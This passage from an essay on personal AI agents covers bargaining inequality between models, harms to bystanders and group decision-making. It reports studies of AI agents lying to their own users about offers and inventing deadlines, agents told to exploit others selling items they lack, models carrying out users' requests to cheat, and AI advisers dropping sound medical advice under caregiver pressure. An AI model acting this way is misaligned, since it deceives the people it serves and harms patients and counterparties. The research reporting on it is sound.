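Although everyone had the same goal and the agents had no information about who had written their instructions, participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in results. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. Gender and personality predicted who did well, but sometimes in the opposite direction from face-to-face bargaining, so people who did badly with an agent would not always have done badly without one. Imas and his co-authors call the ability to instruct an agent well *machine fluency*. They found that better models made little difference.

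Anthropic acknowledges a tension between this finding and its own, but the two studies gave users very different tasks. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a whole strategy and could revise it after each test. Anthropic's participants had a short interview, which was used to produce their agents' instructions. An interview probably reduces the effect of differences in users' skill, so the model accounts for more of the result. If that is right, providers affect who does well by deciding how users give instructions as well as which model each user gets.

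Being tough may be a poor strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large contest in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated with one another. One of the researchers, Michelle Vaccaro, told MIT Sloan that "cold or ruthless" agents tended to do worse.

Agents can earn more by deceiving others than by bargaining hard. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, 20 of which were told to exploit other traders. Across the models tested, those 20 agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling things they didn't have. The share of their agreed sales that went through even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated rose from 15 to 33 per cent. An opposing agent can resist hard haggling by refusing to pay more, but it can't easily check whether a phone described as "like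 new" is. A user may therefore think her agent is better at bargaining when it is only less honest, and the people it deals with bear the cost.

Users can also help their agents by staying involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked from fixed instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another language model. Across seven bargaining games, the side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. There was no gain when the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half the gain when the user answered questions at the start and then left the agent alone. If real users have the same effect, people with time to answer their agent's questions will get better terms than people who delegate because they are busy.

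### When the stronger model wins

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining between shoppers' and merchants' agents over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The study compared a strong agent, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers with the strong one. Sellers with a weak agent received 9.5 per cent less on average and 14 per cent less in the worst case. Because the wholesale cost stays the same, a seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price.

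The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest bargainer in the study, was the seller, the choice of buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. Shoppers usually buy from firms, so if this pattern holds, a firm gains more from upgrading its agent than a shopper does.

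Some weak buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked, which a careful shopper would not do. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, since they tended to accept any price they could afford. Zhu and colleagues point out that this would cost wealthier users the most. But weaker models also tended to buy over budget, which was most serious for users with little to spend.

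GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated Project Deal with real people and goods. The closest test from 2026 is another simulation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 per cent of the joint gain. When they swapped roles, the buyer got 52 per cent. In the lamp example, the buyer would pay about $23 in the first case and about $19.60 in the second. For models from one company, this matches what Anthropic found.

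When models from different companies bargained, the more capable one didn't always get the better deal. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to its rivals' best models, while Google's Gemini took 67 per cent when it bought from its rivals' best models. Users would find such differences hard to predict, since a model that does well on general tests may still concede too easily when it sells.

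Liang and Xu also varied how patient each agent was, by telling it how much a delay would reduce the value of a deal. This affected how the gain was divided more than the choice of model did. Buyers' agents got about 67 per cent of the gain when they were more patient than the sellers' agents and 26 per cent when they were less patient. A user can get a more patient agent without buying a stronger model, as long as her provider lets her set its patience and she knows that she should.

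Better information doesn't guarantee a better price either. In the simulations in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when one side knew less about the car than the other, it usually came out ahead. With two Claude models, buyers who knew less than the seller took about 70 per cent of the gain. Economic theory predicts the reverse. This may be a weakness of current models that providers will fix. If they do, firms that know more about their products than their customers do would benefit.

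### Availability, quality and quantity

These experiments all concern how good each side's agent is. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) treats quality as one of three ways in which people's agents can be unequal. *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. An agent may be unavailable in her country, cost more than she can afford, or handle her language badly. *Quality* includes the intelligence of the underlying model, the agent's speed and reliability, the services it can connect to, and its disposition, such as how readily it concedes. *Quantity* is the number of agents a person or company can run at once.

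Project Deal varied only the model, so it did not test the effects of availability or quantity. The restaurant example in the previous section was mainly about availability, since people without agents lost to people with them. Quantity would matter if a buyer could have fifty agents bargain with fifty lamp sellers at once and then buy from whoever lowered their price the most. Sharp and colleagues note that extra agents help less when they are all alike, because they produce similar results.

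Sharp and colleagues' argument that agents differ from earlier technology depends on the difference between a tool and a delegate. A buyer who uses a tool, such as a price guide, still has to make her own offers and can visit only one shop at a time. A delegate makes the offers for her, and she can send out as many delegates as she can pay for. Two delegates can also bargain directly with each other, so an outcome that used to depend on two people's nerve and patience now depends on their software. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which AI tools helped less experienced workers the most, but they doubt that this levelling effect would last once agents do the whole job.

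Most societies accept that a rich person can hire a better lawyer than her opponent. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether AI agents should meet a stricter standard. They might need to, because a firm can use the same excellent agent against every customer, while a good lawyer can take on only so many cases and most people will never face her. But because agents are easy to copy, a provider could also give every customer an excellent one at little extra cost.

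### Whether a worse price is only a loss of money

Suppose the lamp's buyer pays $26 because her agent bargains poorly, when a better one would have got it for $20. She still gets a lamp she values at $30, at a price she would have accepted herself. On the face of it, all she has lost is $6.

Agency is the ability to make a difference to what happens, which here means being able to influence the price. In Project Deal, asking for a tougher agent would not have helped someone with Haiku much. But people with Opus presumably had no more influence over their prices. They got better prices because Anthropic had assigned them a better model. Both groups lost influence by delegating to agents they could not steer, and people with Haiku also lost money because their model was weaker. If users write their own strategies, as in the study by Imas and colleagues, they keep some influence, but people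 who are good at writing instructions keep more.

A weak agent can also reduce its user's agency directly. Haiku's users completed about two fewer deals each, and someone whose agent fails to buy a bike loses the use of the bike as well as any savings. A weak agent may also commit its user to a deal she would have refused. In Liang and Xu's study, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the best. Being able to walk away protects a person in any bargain, and an agent that ignores her limit removes that protection without her knowledge.

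The size of the total loss matters too. If a tenant could have rented her flat for $1,000 a month and her agent settles for $1,060, she loses $720 a year. She can probably absorb that once. If the same weak agent also negotiates her wages, insurance and phone contract, the combined losses could leave her unable to afford to move for a better job. That would reduce her agency considerably, even though each deal alone cost her only money.

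### Contesting a disadvantage that nobody can see

A person who bargains badly in a shop can learn from it. She may notice that the seller accepted too quickly, or hear from a friend who paid less, and next time she can start with a lower offer or go elsewhere. If her agent bargains badly, she sees only the final price. To object, she would have to know roughly what a better agent would have got, but in an ordinary market nobody repeats the same sale with a better agent to find out.

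A user who asks her own agent about the negotiation may not get an accurate answer. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, users could not see what the two agents wrote to each other, and in 14.3 per cent of games the user's own agent treated her in ways the researchers classed as misaligned. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another claimed that its user had two minutes to object, although there was no time limit. This behaviour was unrelated to the final payout, so a user couldn't have detected it by checking whether she had got a good price.

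Someone who uses an agent might blame the market for a bad price when the cause was the model she had been given. She would then have no reason to change providers or pay for a better agent. A sceptic could reply that prices have always been opaque. Most people who buy a used car never find out what the dealer would have accepted, and nobody concludes that they have lost their agency. This objection has some force, but a person who haggles for herself at least knows who is haggling and can try to improve. And if an agent's provider could move its user to a cheaper model without telling her, she would be exposed to the kind of unchecked power that concerns Pettit, even if the provider never used it.

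People may still be able to contest the disadvantage, because it shows up clearly across many sales even though no one can see it in a single one. Anthropic found it by having different models sell the same things, and a consumer organisation could do the same with lamps and phone contracts. Providers could find it in their own records. A user's ability to object therefore depends on whether someone else runs such tests and publishes the results, which may depend on what rules on agent quality require.

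Even then, it is unclear whom she would complain about. The other side asked for a price and her agent agreed to it. Sharp and colleagues point out that the law handles such cases badly because the harm can build up from many small imbalances, with no single clear wrong. A buyer who loses $2.45 on each of a hundred purchases has lost $245, but none of the purchases is worth a lawsuit on its own.

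Some people may also see the difference and not mind. A person who wants her old bike gone by Saturday might be happy with $38, especially if the agent saves her an evening of messages. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. This is a reason to let people choose a cheap agent, but they can only choose sensibly if they know roughly how much worse their deals will be.

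### Shoppers' agents and firms' agents

The strongest argument for using personal agents in bargaining is that most consumers are already at a disadvantage. A car salesman negotiates every day, while his customers do it once every few years and often dislike it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs, the time and effort of finding a deal and agreeing on its terms. This effort is a smaller burden for a firm that spreads it over thousands of sales than for someone buying one car. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could compare offers, flag deceptive prices and negotiate for people who would never do so themselves.

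Even a bad agent can help someone who never haggles. When Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 act as the seller, a buyer's agent using GPT-3.5 got an average of 3 per cent off the retail price, and one using DeepSeek-R1 got 6 per cent. A shopper who never haggles pays full price, so against that seller she would gain about as much by moving from no agent to GPT-3.5 as by moving from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1.

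But this assumes that firms will go on selling as they do now. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has already deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers, and firms including Boeing and BP use similar services. Firms could use the same technology to bargain with consumers. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers using small models on their phones to bargain with merchants who run large ones in data centres.

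Suppose a shopper who haggles by hand with a salesman pays $26 for a lamp. With an agent, she might pay $20. If the shop then replaces the salesman with an agent, she might pay $24, still less than $26. But her neighbour, who haggles by hand, must now haggle with the shop's agent too, and pays $28. The neighbour is worse off because other people's agents made it worthwhile for the shop to get one.

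A shop can also respond by raising its prices. Suppose it needs an average of $100 per sale, and 60 per cent of its customers have agents that always get 10 per cent off. It can set the list price at about $106, so that customers with agents pay $96 and everyone else pays $106. Without agents, everyone would have paid $100. The people with agents have gained at the expense of those without, and the shop has lost nothing. If everyone had an agent, the shop could list the item at $111 and they would all pay $100 again.

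Competition between shops makes this harder. If the buyer's agent finds another shop selling the same lamp for $18, the first shop can't charge her more than that, however good its agent is. The bargaining range shrinks from $20 to $8, which also reduces the most a poor bargainer can lose. Searching for alternatives may therefore protect people with weak agents better than a stronger bargaining model would, and a fairly simple agent can do it. Agents might also let buyers bargain as a group, which would give each buyer a stronger position than bargaining alone.

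Firms can weaken this protection too. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. Some companies already block outside agents. The protection also does little for people who can't easily switch. A tenant whose lease is up for renewal would have to move to use a better offer, and someone claiming on an insurance policy can't take the claim to another insurer. In such cases the range of possible terms stays wide, and the outcome depends much more on whose agent bargains better.

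## Preferences about other people and conduct left to agents

In the examples so far, agents have harmed other people only as a by-product. The office manager wanted somewhere to meet and the lamp's buyer wanted a low price, and neither cared how the people who lost out lived. But some preferences are about how other people live, and an agent can satisfy them only by acting on those people.

Suppose a man wants the owner of the flat across the road to stop letting it to tourists. He has always been free to complain to the council, and he did so once, on a form that took him forty minutes. Now he asks his agent to deal with the problem. The agent checks the letting site every morning and files a complaint about noise, bins or parking whenever new guests arrive. By the end of the summer the owner has sixty complaints to answer, all accurate, and she may well give up letting the flat.

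### Preferences about one's own life and about other people's

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, which concern what goods or opportunities others receive. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts his example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances (a personal preference) or because he has contempt for black people (an external one). The man across the road has a personal preference if rolling suitcases wake him at six, and an external one if he thinks nobody should let a home to tourists. He might make the same complaints either way, so an agent that learned from them couldn't tell which preference it was serving.

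Dworkin argued that a government adding up people's preferences should count only the personal ones. Otherwise, he said, a person's prospects would depend partly on how much others like her, which is a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. But he still excludes external preferences, because a method meant to show everyone equal concern can't consistently give weight to a wish that some people get less of it.

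Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority. Suppose that driving out one family takes 1,000 units of well-being from it and gives each prejudiced neighbour 1 unit. With 1,001 such neighbours, driving the family out increases total well-being. R. M. Hare thought such cases too fantastic to test a moral theory, because real prejudice is never that intense. But Chang points out that prejudice needn't be intense if enough people share it. Agents could make weak prejudices matter in practice too, because even a faint dislike is enough to prompt a complaint when complaining takes no effort. The man across the road, for example, disliked the tourists only enough to fill in one form.

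Dworkin was writing about public policy, though, and a personal agent doesn't add up a population's preferences. An argument by the economist John Harsanyi applies better to agents because it concerns what one person owes another. He held that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige him to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. By the same reasoning, an agent's duty to its user wouldn't extend to helping him torment the flat's owner.

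Making agents ignore all external preferences would be far too strict, because many of these preferences are kind. People want their mother to see a good doctor and their friend to get the job. Dworkin would exclude these preferences too, because sympathy for some people puts others at a disadvantage. That rule is reasonable for a legislature, but an agent that followed it couldn't carry out kind requests such as sending flowers to a friend.

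He would even exclude preferences about one's own life that come from one's moral views. Chang thinks this goes too far, because it would treat an environmentalist's recycling as a distortion to correct. In his view, people may let their morals decide what they read, buy or eat, but may not impose those morals on others against their will. An agent could apply this rule more easily than a test of motives. It can find three clinics for the user's mother and ask her which she prefers, but it shouldn't book the operation just because the user thinks she ought to have it.

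### When the user asks about someone else's care

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested whether AI advisers resist a user's preference about another person's treatment. A language model wrote their 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, and each case concerns an older parent, a child or an animal. A simulated caregiver asks an AI doctor or vet what to do, in a conversation of up to five rounds. The clinical facts are the same in every version of a case, but the caregiver asks neutral questions in some versions and wants a particular option that is worse for the patient in others.

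Five of the six main models gave appropriate advice at first in 88 to 96 per cent of neutral cases, and the sixth did so in 74 per cent. Mishra and colleagues then followed the cases each model had got right. By the fifth round, the models had switched to inappropriate advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often when the caregiver wanted the worse option than when the questions were neutral. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 7 per cent of cases at the first response, 42 per cent after one follow-up and 70 per cent by the fifth round, compared with about 19 per cent after five rounds of neutral questions.

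How caregivers spoke mattered less than what they asked for. Showing fear or claiming to know the patient best, without requesting the worse option, added only 2 to 7 points to the switching rate on average. Giving practical reasons for the request, such as the better care being hard to manage, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's switching rate to 65 per cent, from 34 per cent for the request alone. In Dworkin's terms, a caregiver who wants less work has a personal preference, even though the patient gets the worse care, so a rule against external preferences wouldn't have protected these patients.

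In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option, and found no statistically distinguishable difference overall in how far the two requests swayed the models. One would hope for a difference, because a patient who turns down recommended care is deciding about her own body, and a model that goes along with her may be respecting her autonomy. Her child's request doesn't have that authority. In conversations with caregivers, the models also often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted.

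One language model wrote the caregivers' messages and another judged most of the advice. However, two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found more switching when caregivers wanted the worse option. The study counts a case as a failure from the first bad answer, even if the adviser would have corrected itself a moment later. A real caregiver might accept the first objection instead of pressing for four more rounds. The systems in the study only gave advice, whereas a personal agent with access to the pharmacy account could place the order.

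### Sen's prude and his lewd neighbour

An agent can't always avoid taking sides by satisfying everyone, including bystanders. The economist Amartya Sen proved that this can be impossible even with two people.

Sen (1970) proves in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule for turning individuals' preferences into a choice for society can meet three conditions at once. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for every logically possible combination of preferences. The *Pareto principle* requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone does. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options that differ only in something private, such as the colour of their own walls.

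His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
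| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between the lewd man reading the book and nobody reading it, only his own reading is at stake, so he decides, and his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If the choice is between nobody reading it and the prude reading it, the prude decides, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it ranks above the lewd man reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option society picks, another ranks above it.

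External preferences cause the circle. If each man cared only about his own reading, they wouldn't agree that the prude should be the one to read the book. Society could also ignore their external preferences, and then the lewd man would read the book and the prude wouldn't. Both men would rather have the prude read it instead, even though the first outcome looks like the obvious liberal result.

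Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (a different Mishra from the one in the caregiving study), applied Sen's theorem to AI models trained on many people's ratings. He concluded that no democratically trained model can respect everyone's private preferences, and that developers should instead build models for particular groups of users. The first conclusion is too strong, because Sen showed only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict. The conflict may never arise among people who care little about each other's private choices.

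Giving each person their own agent takes Mishra's advice as far as it can go. Sen's theorem is about societies, so applying it to personal agents is an inference, but separate agents don't seem to remove the problem. Even if the prude and the lewd man each had an agent that served him perfectly, there would still be only one book between them. An agent told to satisfy everybody's preferences would have to either override one man's choice about his own reading or leave both men with a result they like less than another available one.

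### Letting people trade their rights

Allan Gibbard answered in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. The prude agrees to read the book, and the lewd man agrees not to read it. Both prefer this outcome, each has used his right by bargaining with it, and the Pareto principle holds.

Sen objected that Gibbard's system always sacrifices people's rights over their own lives to their wish to meddle in other people's. Chang replies that it sacrifices a person's rights only when that person cares more about meddling, and that correcting his priorities would be illiberal. Sen also pointed out that the lewd man can't check whether the prude reads the book. Chang treats this as a practical difficulty that doesn't show the trade would be bad if it happened. He cites other work on such difficulties, including Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, on how cheaters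 can manipulate Gibbard's system.

Sen's last reply was that either man might refuse to trade because he believes people should mind their own business. Chang answers that in this case they don't both prefer the trade, so the Pareto principle doesn't require it. Sen could still insist that both would be *happier* if the prude read the book, whatever they choose. The dispute is then about whether "preferring" something means being happier with it or choosing it. The difference matters in practice for an agent, which could estimate either one from its user's data and get different answers.

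None of these writers had personal agents in mind, but agents would make Gibbard's trades much easier. They could find someone willing to sell a right, agree a price in seconds and check a reading app to see whether the prude had done the agreed reading. That check would solve Sen's enforcement problem by having one man's agent monitor what another man reads. The man across the road could offer the flat's owner $500 to stop letting to tourists. If she accepts, that seems better than sixty complaints.

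The trade respects her right only if she is the one who gives it up. If her agent predicts from her past choices that she would accept $500, and agrees on her behalf, Gibbard's argument no longer applies, because it depends on a decision she hasn't made. A person who is short of money may also sell a right that a richer neighbour would keep. A bystander who has no agent, or who never hears about the offer, can't trade.

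### Rights as permissions to act

The other main answer separates rights from the ranking of outcomes. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people exercise their rights as they choose, and society can only choose among the possibilities that remain. Suzumura traces a series of formal accounts back to this idea, by Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others, which borrow from game theory. Roughly, they treat a person's right as the actions open to her, and the outcome as the result of everyone's actions.

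On this account, the prude may read the book or leave it, and so may the lewd man if it is available. The prude leaves it and the lewd man reads it. Nobody's rights are violated, because neither man had a right to a particular result. But both would have preferred that the prude read it instead of the lewd man, so the outcome violates the Pareto principle. Nozick accepts this because he gives rights priority.

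This idea could be extended to agents as a simple rule that an agent may do for its user whatever the user is permitted to do, and nothing more. It may ask the neighbour to turn the music down, but it may not log in to her account and cancel the party. An agent could follow this rule without knowing what the neighbour prefers, which is a large advantage when it has never dealt with her. The rule would also stop an agent from sacrificing one bystander to benefit several others.

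But societies developed most of these permissions for people, who get tired. Everyone may complain to the council, and the council can cope because few people complain more than once. The man with sixty accurate complaints is within his rights each time, just as the office manager's agent followed the calendar's rules. So somebody would have to set limits on how often an agent may use these permissions.

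### Whether people cheat more through a machine

An agent pursuing an ordinary aim can also wrong other people by lying for its user. Whether it does depends on what users ask for and which requests the agent carries out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that studied both.

The first experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. An honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

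The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Some of those using the machine had to give it a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". Others trained it on one of three sets of example reports, choosing between honest, partly inflated and all sixes. A third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

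| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with example data | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. People can turn a dial part of the way towards profit without quite admitting to themselves that they are lying, which they would have to do if they wrote "report a six". The drop among people who wrote explicit rules surprised the researchers, because those rules aren't vague.

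About half of participants chose to delegate regardless of which interface they had, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the interface allowed vague instructions, which made cheating more comfortable. In a supplementary study, however, participants who could choose an agent based on its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

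Most users tell personal agents what to do in ordinary language, so a later experiment is closer to the products now on sale. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, though independent raters put the figure at 40 per cent. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, but many of the human agents reported honestly even though that cost them money.

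In these experiments, cheating took money only from whoever paid for the study. The researchers then ran a version in which participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, and machines roughly 60 to 95 per cent. If easier delegation led ten times as many people to delegate, there would be ten times as many lies even if nobody's character had changed. Köbis and colleagues note, however, that machines may leave more evidence behind.

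Warnings to the machine helped. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best and did more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such bans are hard to use widely because a provider would have to anticipate each way to cheat and write a ban for it.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Current models do vary in how they treat other people, as Paliskara and colleagues found when agents shared a computing budget. So how an agent treats a bystander may depend on which company its user pays.

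An interface that makes users say step by step what they want done might also protect other people, but users buy agents to avoid that work. The request "Get my deposit back" specifies a goal and leaves the method open, much like the dial. After trying the task and both kinds of delegation, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, but reporting ten die rolls or one tax form is much less work than a year of errands.

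### Impartial cars for everyone else

Two of the researchers behind the cheating experiments, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, had earlier worked with Azim Shariff on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), which reports six online surveys about self-driving cars that can't avoid a crash. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passenger at all costs. They also disapproved of making the sacrificing kind compulsory, and were less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law.

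In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving passengers in self-driving cars a control they could set anywhere from putting other people first, through impartiality, to putting themselves first. People disagree about such choices, and if passengers can't make them, manufacturers will. A passenger who has chosen a setting can also reasonably be held accountable for it.

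But the surveys suggest that many people would choose a selfish setting. Suppose that this setting reduces a person's own risk of death by 1 in a million a year and adds a total of 3 in a million to the risks that others face. Each person does better by choosing it, whatever the rest do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk falls by 1 in a million because of their own car and rises by 3 in a million because of other people's, leaving them worse off by 2 in a million. The diners who all paid for agents and ended up with the same chance of a table as before were in a similar position.

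Another worry from the die-roll experiments is that a dial makes it easy to be selfish without feeling selfish. A setting for how considerate an agent should be would probably have the same weakness. People might sincerely want agents in general to release unused tables promptly and still tell their own to hold one until eight o'clock. This is a guess based on experiments with small sums of money and surveys about hypothetical crashes.

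Bonnefon and his co-authors warned that compulsory impartiality could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying a safer kind of car. That warning applies less well to personal agents. If people refuse to buy safer cars, pedestrians continue to die in accidents the cars would have prevented, whereas refusing to use a considerate booking agent leaves other diners in mostly the same position as before.

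### People who never chose to deal with an agent

A hairdresser who works alone has to stop cutting to answer the phone. Customers used to ring two or three salons before choosing one, because each call took their time too. If agents ring every salon in town to compare prices, she might get forty calls a day at two minutes each, which is an hour and twenty minutes. She can't tell in advance which calls will lead to a booking, so she can't safely ignore any. She could get her own agent to answer, but then other people's use of agents would have made that decision for her, even though she wasn't competing with them.

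Approval checks don't help the other person, because the user is the one who approves. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some agents sent every message without asking, others asked before each one, and others asked only when they detected something sensitive. People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages worried less about privacy than those who had to approve everything, and they were better at spotting leaks, perhaps because they paid more attention to the few messages they saw.

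The secrets in that experiment were the users' own, and software played the colleagues and relatives. In a real family chat, an agent planning a holiday for a user might explain that her brother can't walk far because of his operation. It may well flag this as sensitive, but it will ask her whether to send it, and she may not know that he hasn't told their cousins.

The brother is in much the same position when the agent only stores the fact. Unless the provider accepts requests from non-users, the guests in Meta's dinner-party example have to find out what Muse has stored about them and then ask the host to delete it. If a woman has twelve friends who use agents from the same provider, one agent may have stored facts about her diet, another about her divorce and a third about the job she is quietly applying for. She told each of these things to one person. If the provider can combine these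 records, it has a fairly complete account of someone who never signed up, which gives it the sort of power over her that Pettit calls domination.

She can protect herself by telling her friends less. But she would lose some of the conversations in which people work out what they think about a divorce or a new job, and her friends might never learn why she was confiding in them less.

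## How personal agents change a group's ability to decide together

A group that governs itself has to form some shared view, decide by a procedure that its members can contest, and then carry out its decision. If most members have personal agents, the group may lose some of its ability to do these things, even though nobody intends this. But agents also make it much easier to find people who want the same thing and reach an agreement with them, which most groups struggle to do.

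### Decisions that nobody makes

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the railway in Ithaca, New York, the one reliable way into and out of the town in bad weather. People mostly drove or flew, and the railway ended its passenger service because too few bought tickets. Each traveller had chosen sensibly between a train and a car on a particular day, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the train altogether. Kahn thought they might well have paid to keep it.

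Personal agents could do the same to a town's only pharmacy. Suppose each of 1,000 households spends $40 a month there on routine items that an online seller would deliver for $36. The pharmacy needs $24,000 a month in sales to stay open, so it can lose up to 400 households. Having a pharmacist nearby when a child falls ill is worth $10 a month to 700 of the households and nothing to the other 300.

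Each agent finds the cheaper seller and moves its user's order there, saving the user $4 a month. Losing one household's $40 barely affects whether the pharmacy survives, but once all the agents have done this, it closes. The 700 households that cared about keeping it have each saved $4 and lost something worth $10. A proposal that everyone keep buying locally would have passed a town vote by 700 to 300.

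Shops closed in this way long before agents existed. But comparing prices is tedious, so many people kept using the nearest shop. Those who went elsewhere still sometimes passed by, saw the half-empty shelves and heard that the pharmacist was worried. An agent compares prices for its user and saves her the visits, so she may not learn of the problem until the pharmacy closes.

She could tell her agent that she values the pharmacy, but if she acted alone, she would pay $4 more a month and it would still close. A conditional promise would help, in which she agrees to keep buying there if at least 599 other households do the same. People rarely make such promises because someone has to collect them, but agents could do that in an afternoon. If all 700 households that care signed up, the pharmacy would have sales of $28,000. Up to 100 of them could then drop out without closing it, so some would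 be tempted to let the others pay to keep it open.

### Fewer reasons to talk to one another

The town could have held that vote only if people had noticed the problem and talked about it. Agents might make both less likely by selecting the information people see and by making it easy to leave.

Suppose the council proposes closing a street to cars. A cyclist's agent tells her about the new bike lane, and a shopkeeper's agent warns him about deliveries. Both summaries are accurate and relevant to their readers. A father's agent doesn't mention the plan, because his children's school is on the other side of town. If the three met, the cyclist and the shopkeeper would have to work out that they were discussing the same proposal, and the father would be hearing about it for the first time.

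Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to filter posts and search results for their users, and they mostly welcome this, because much online content exists to hold people's attention or sell them something. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, also want people to choose their own filters instead of accepting the platform's. However, they worry about social mediation, their term for how communities build trust and settle what to believe. They think social media platforms have damaged this process by replacing it with an artificial version that the platforms control, and that AI could do far greater harm. They therefore want agents to serve communities as well as individuals, and to work with one another across different companies' systems.

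A loyal filter would solve only part of this problem. It would stop a platform from deciding what the cyclist sees, but she still wouldn't hear about the shopkeeper's deliveries unless she wanted to know what her neighbours think and her agent detected that interest.

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between *exit* (leaving an organisation that is getting worse) and *voice* (staying and complaining). Suppose 60 families use a poor after-school club, and the parents in 12 of them care enough to organise a meeting about it. If their agents find them places at a better club within a day, those 12 families leave and nobody calls the meeting. The other 48 keep the same club but lose the people most likely to improve it. Exit can also help the families who stay, because losing a fifth of its fees gives the club a good reason to improve. Its managers may also listen to parents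 sooner if they know that parents can leave easily.

Reisman and Whitt argue from experience with social media and don't measure how agents affect public discussion. To test the claim about filters, researchers could give some residents' groups agents that summarise local news for each member and give other groups one shared summary. After a few months, they could ask members to explain the reasons of people they disagree with. To test the claim about exit, they would need to find out whether the people who left would have complained if they had stayed.

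### When different people get similar advice

If most personal agents run on a few models, people may receive similar suggestions, even though each agent works from a different person's preferences. The best-known early evidence is an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in which some people could get plot ideas from a language model before writing a short story. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more like one another.

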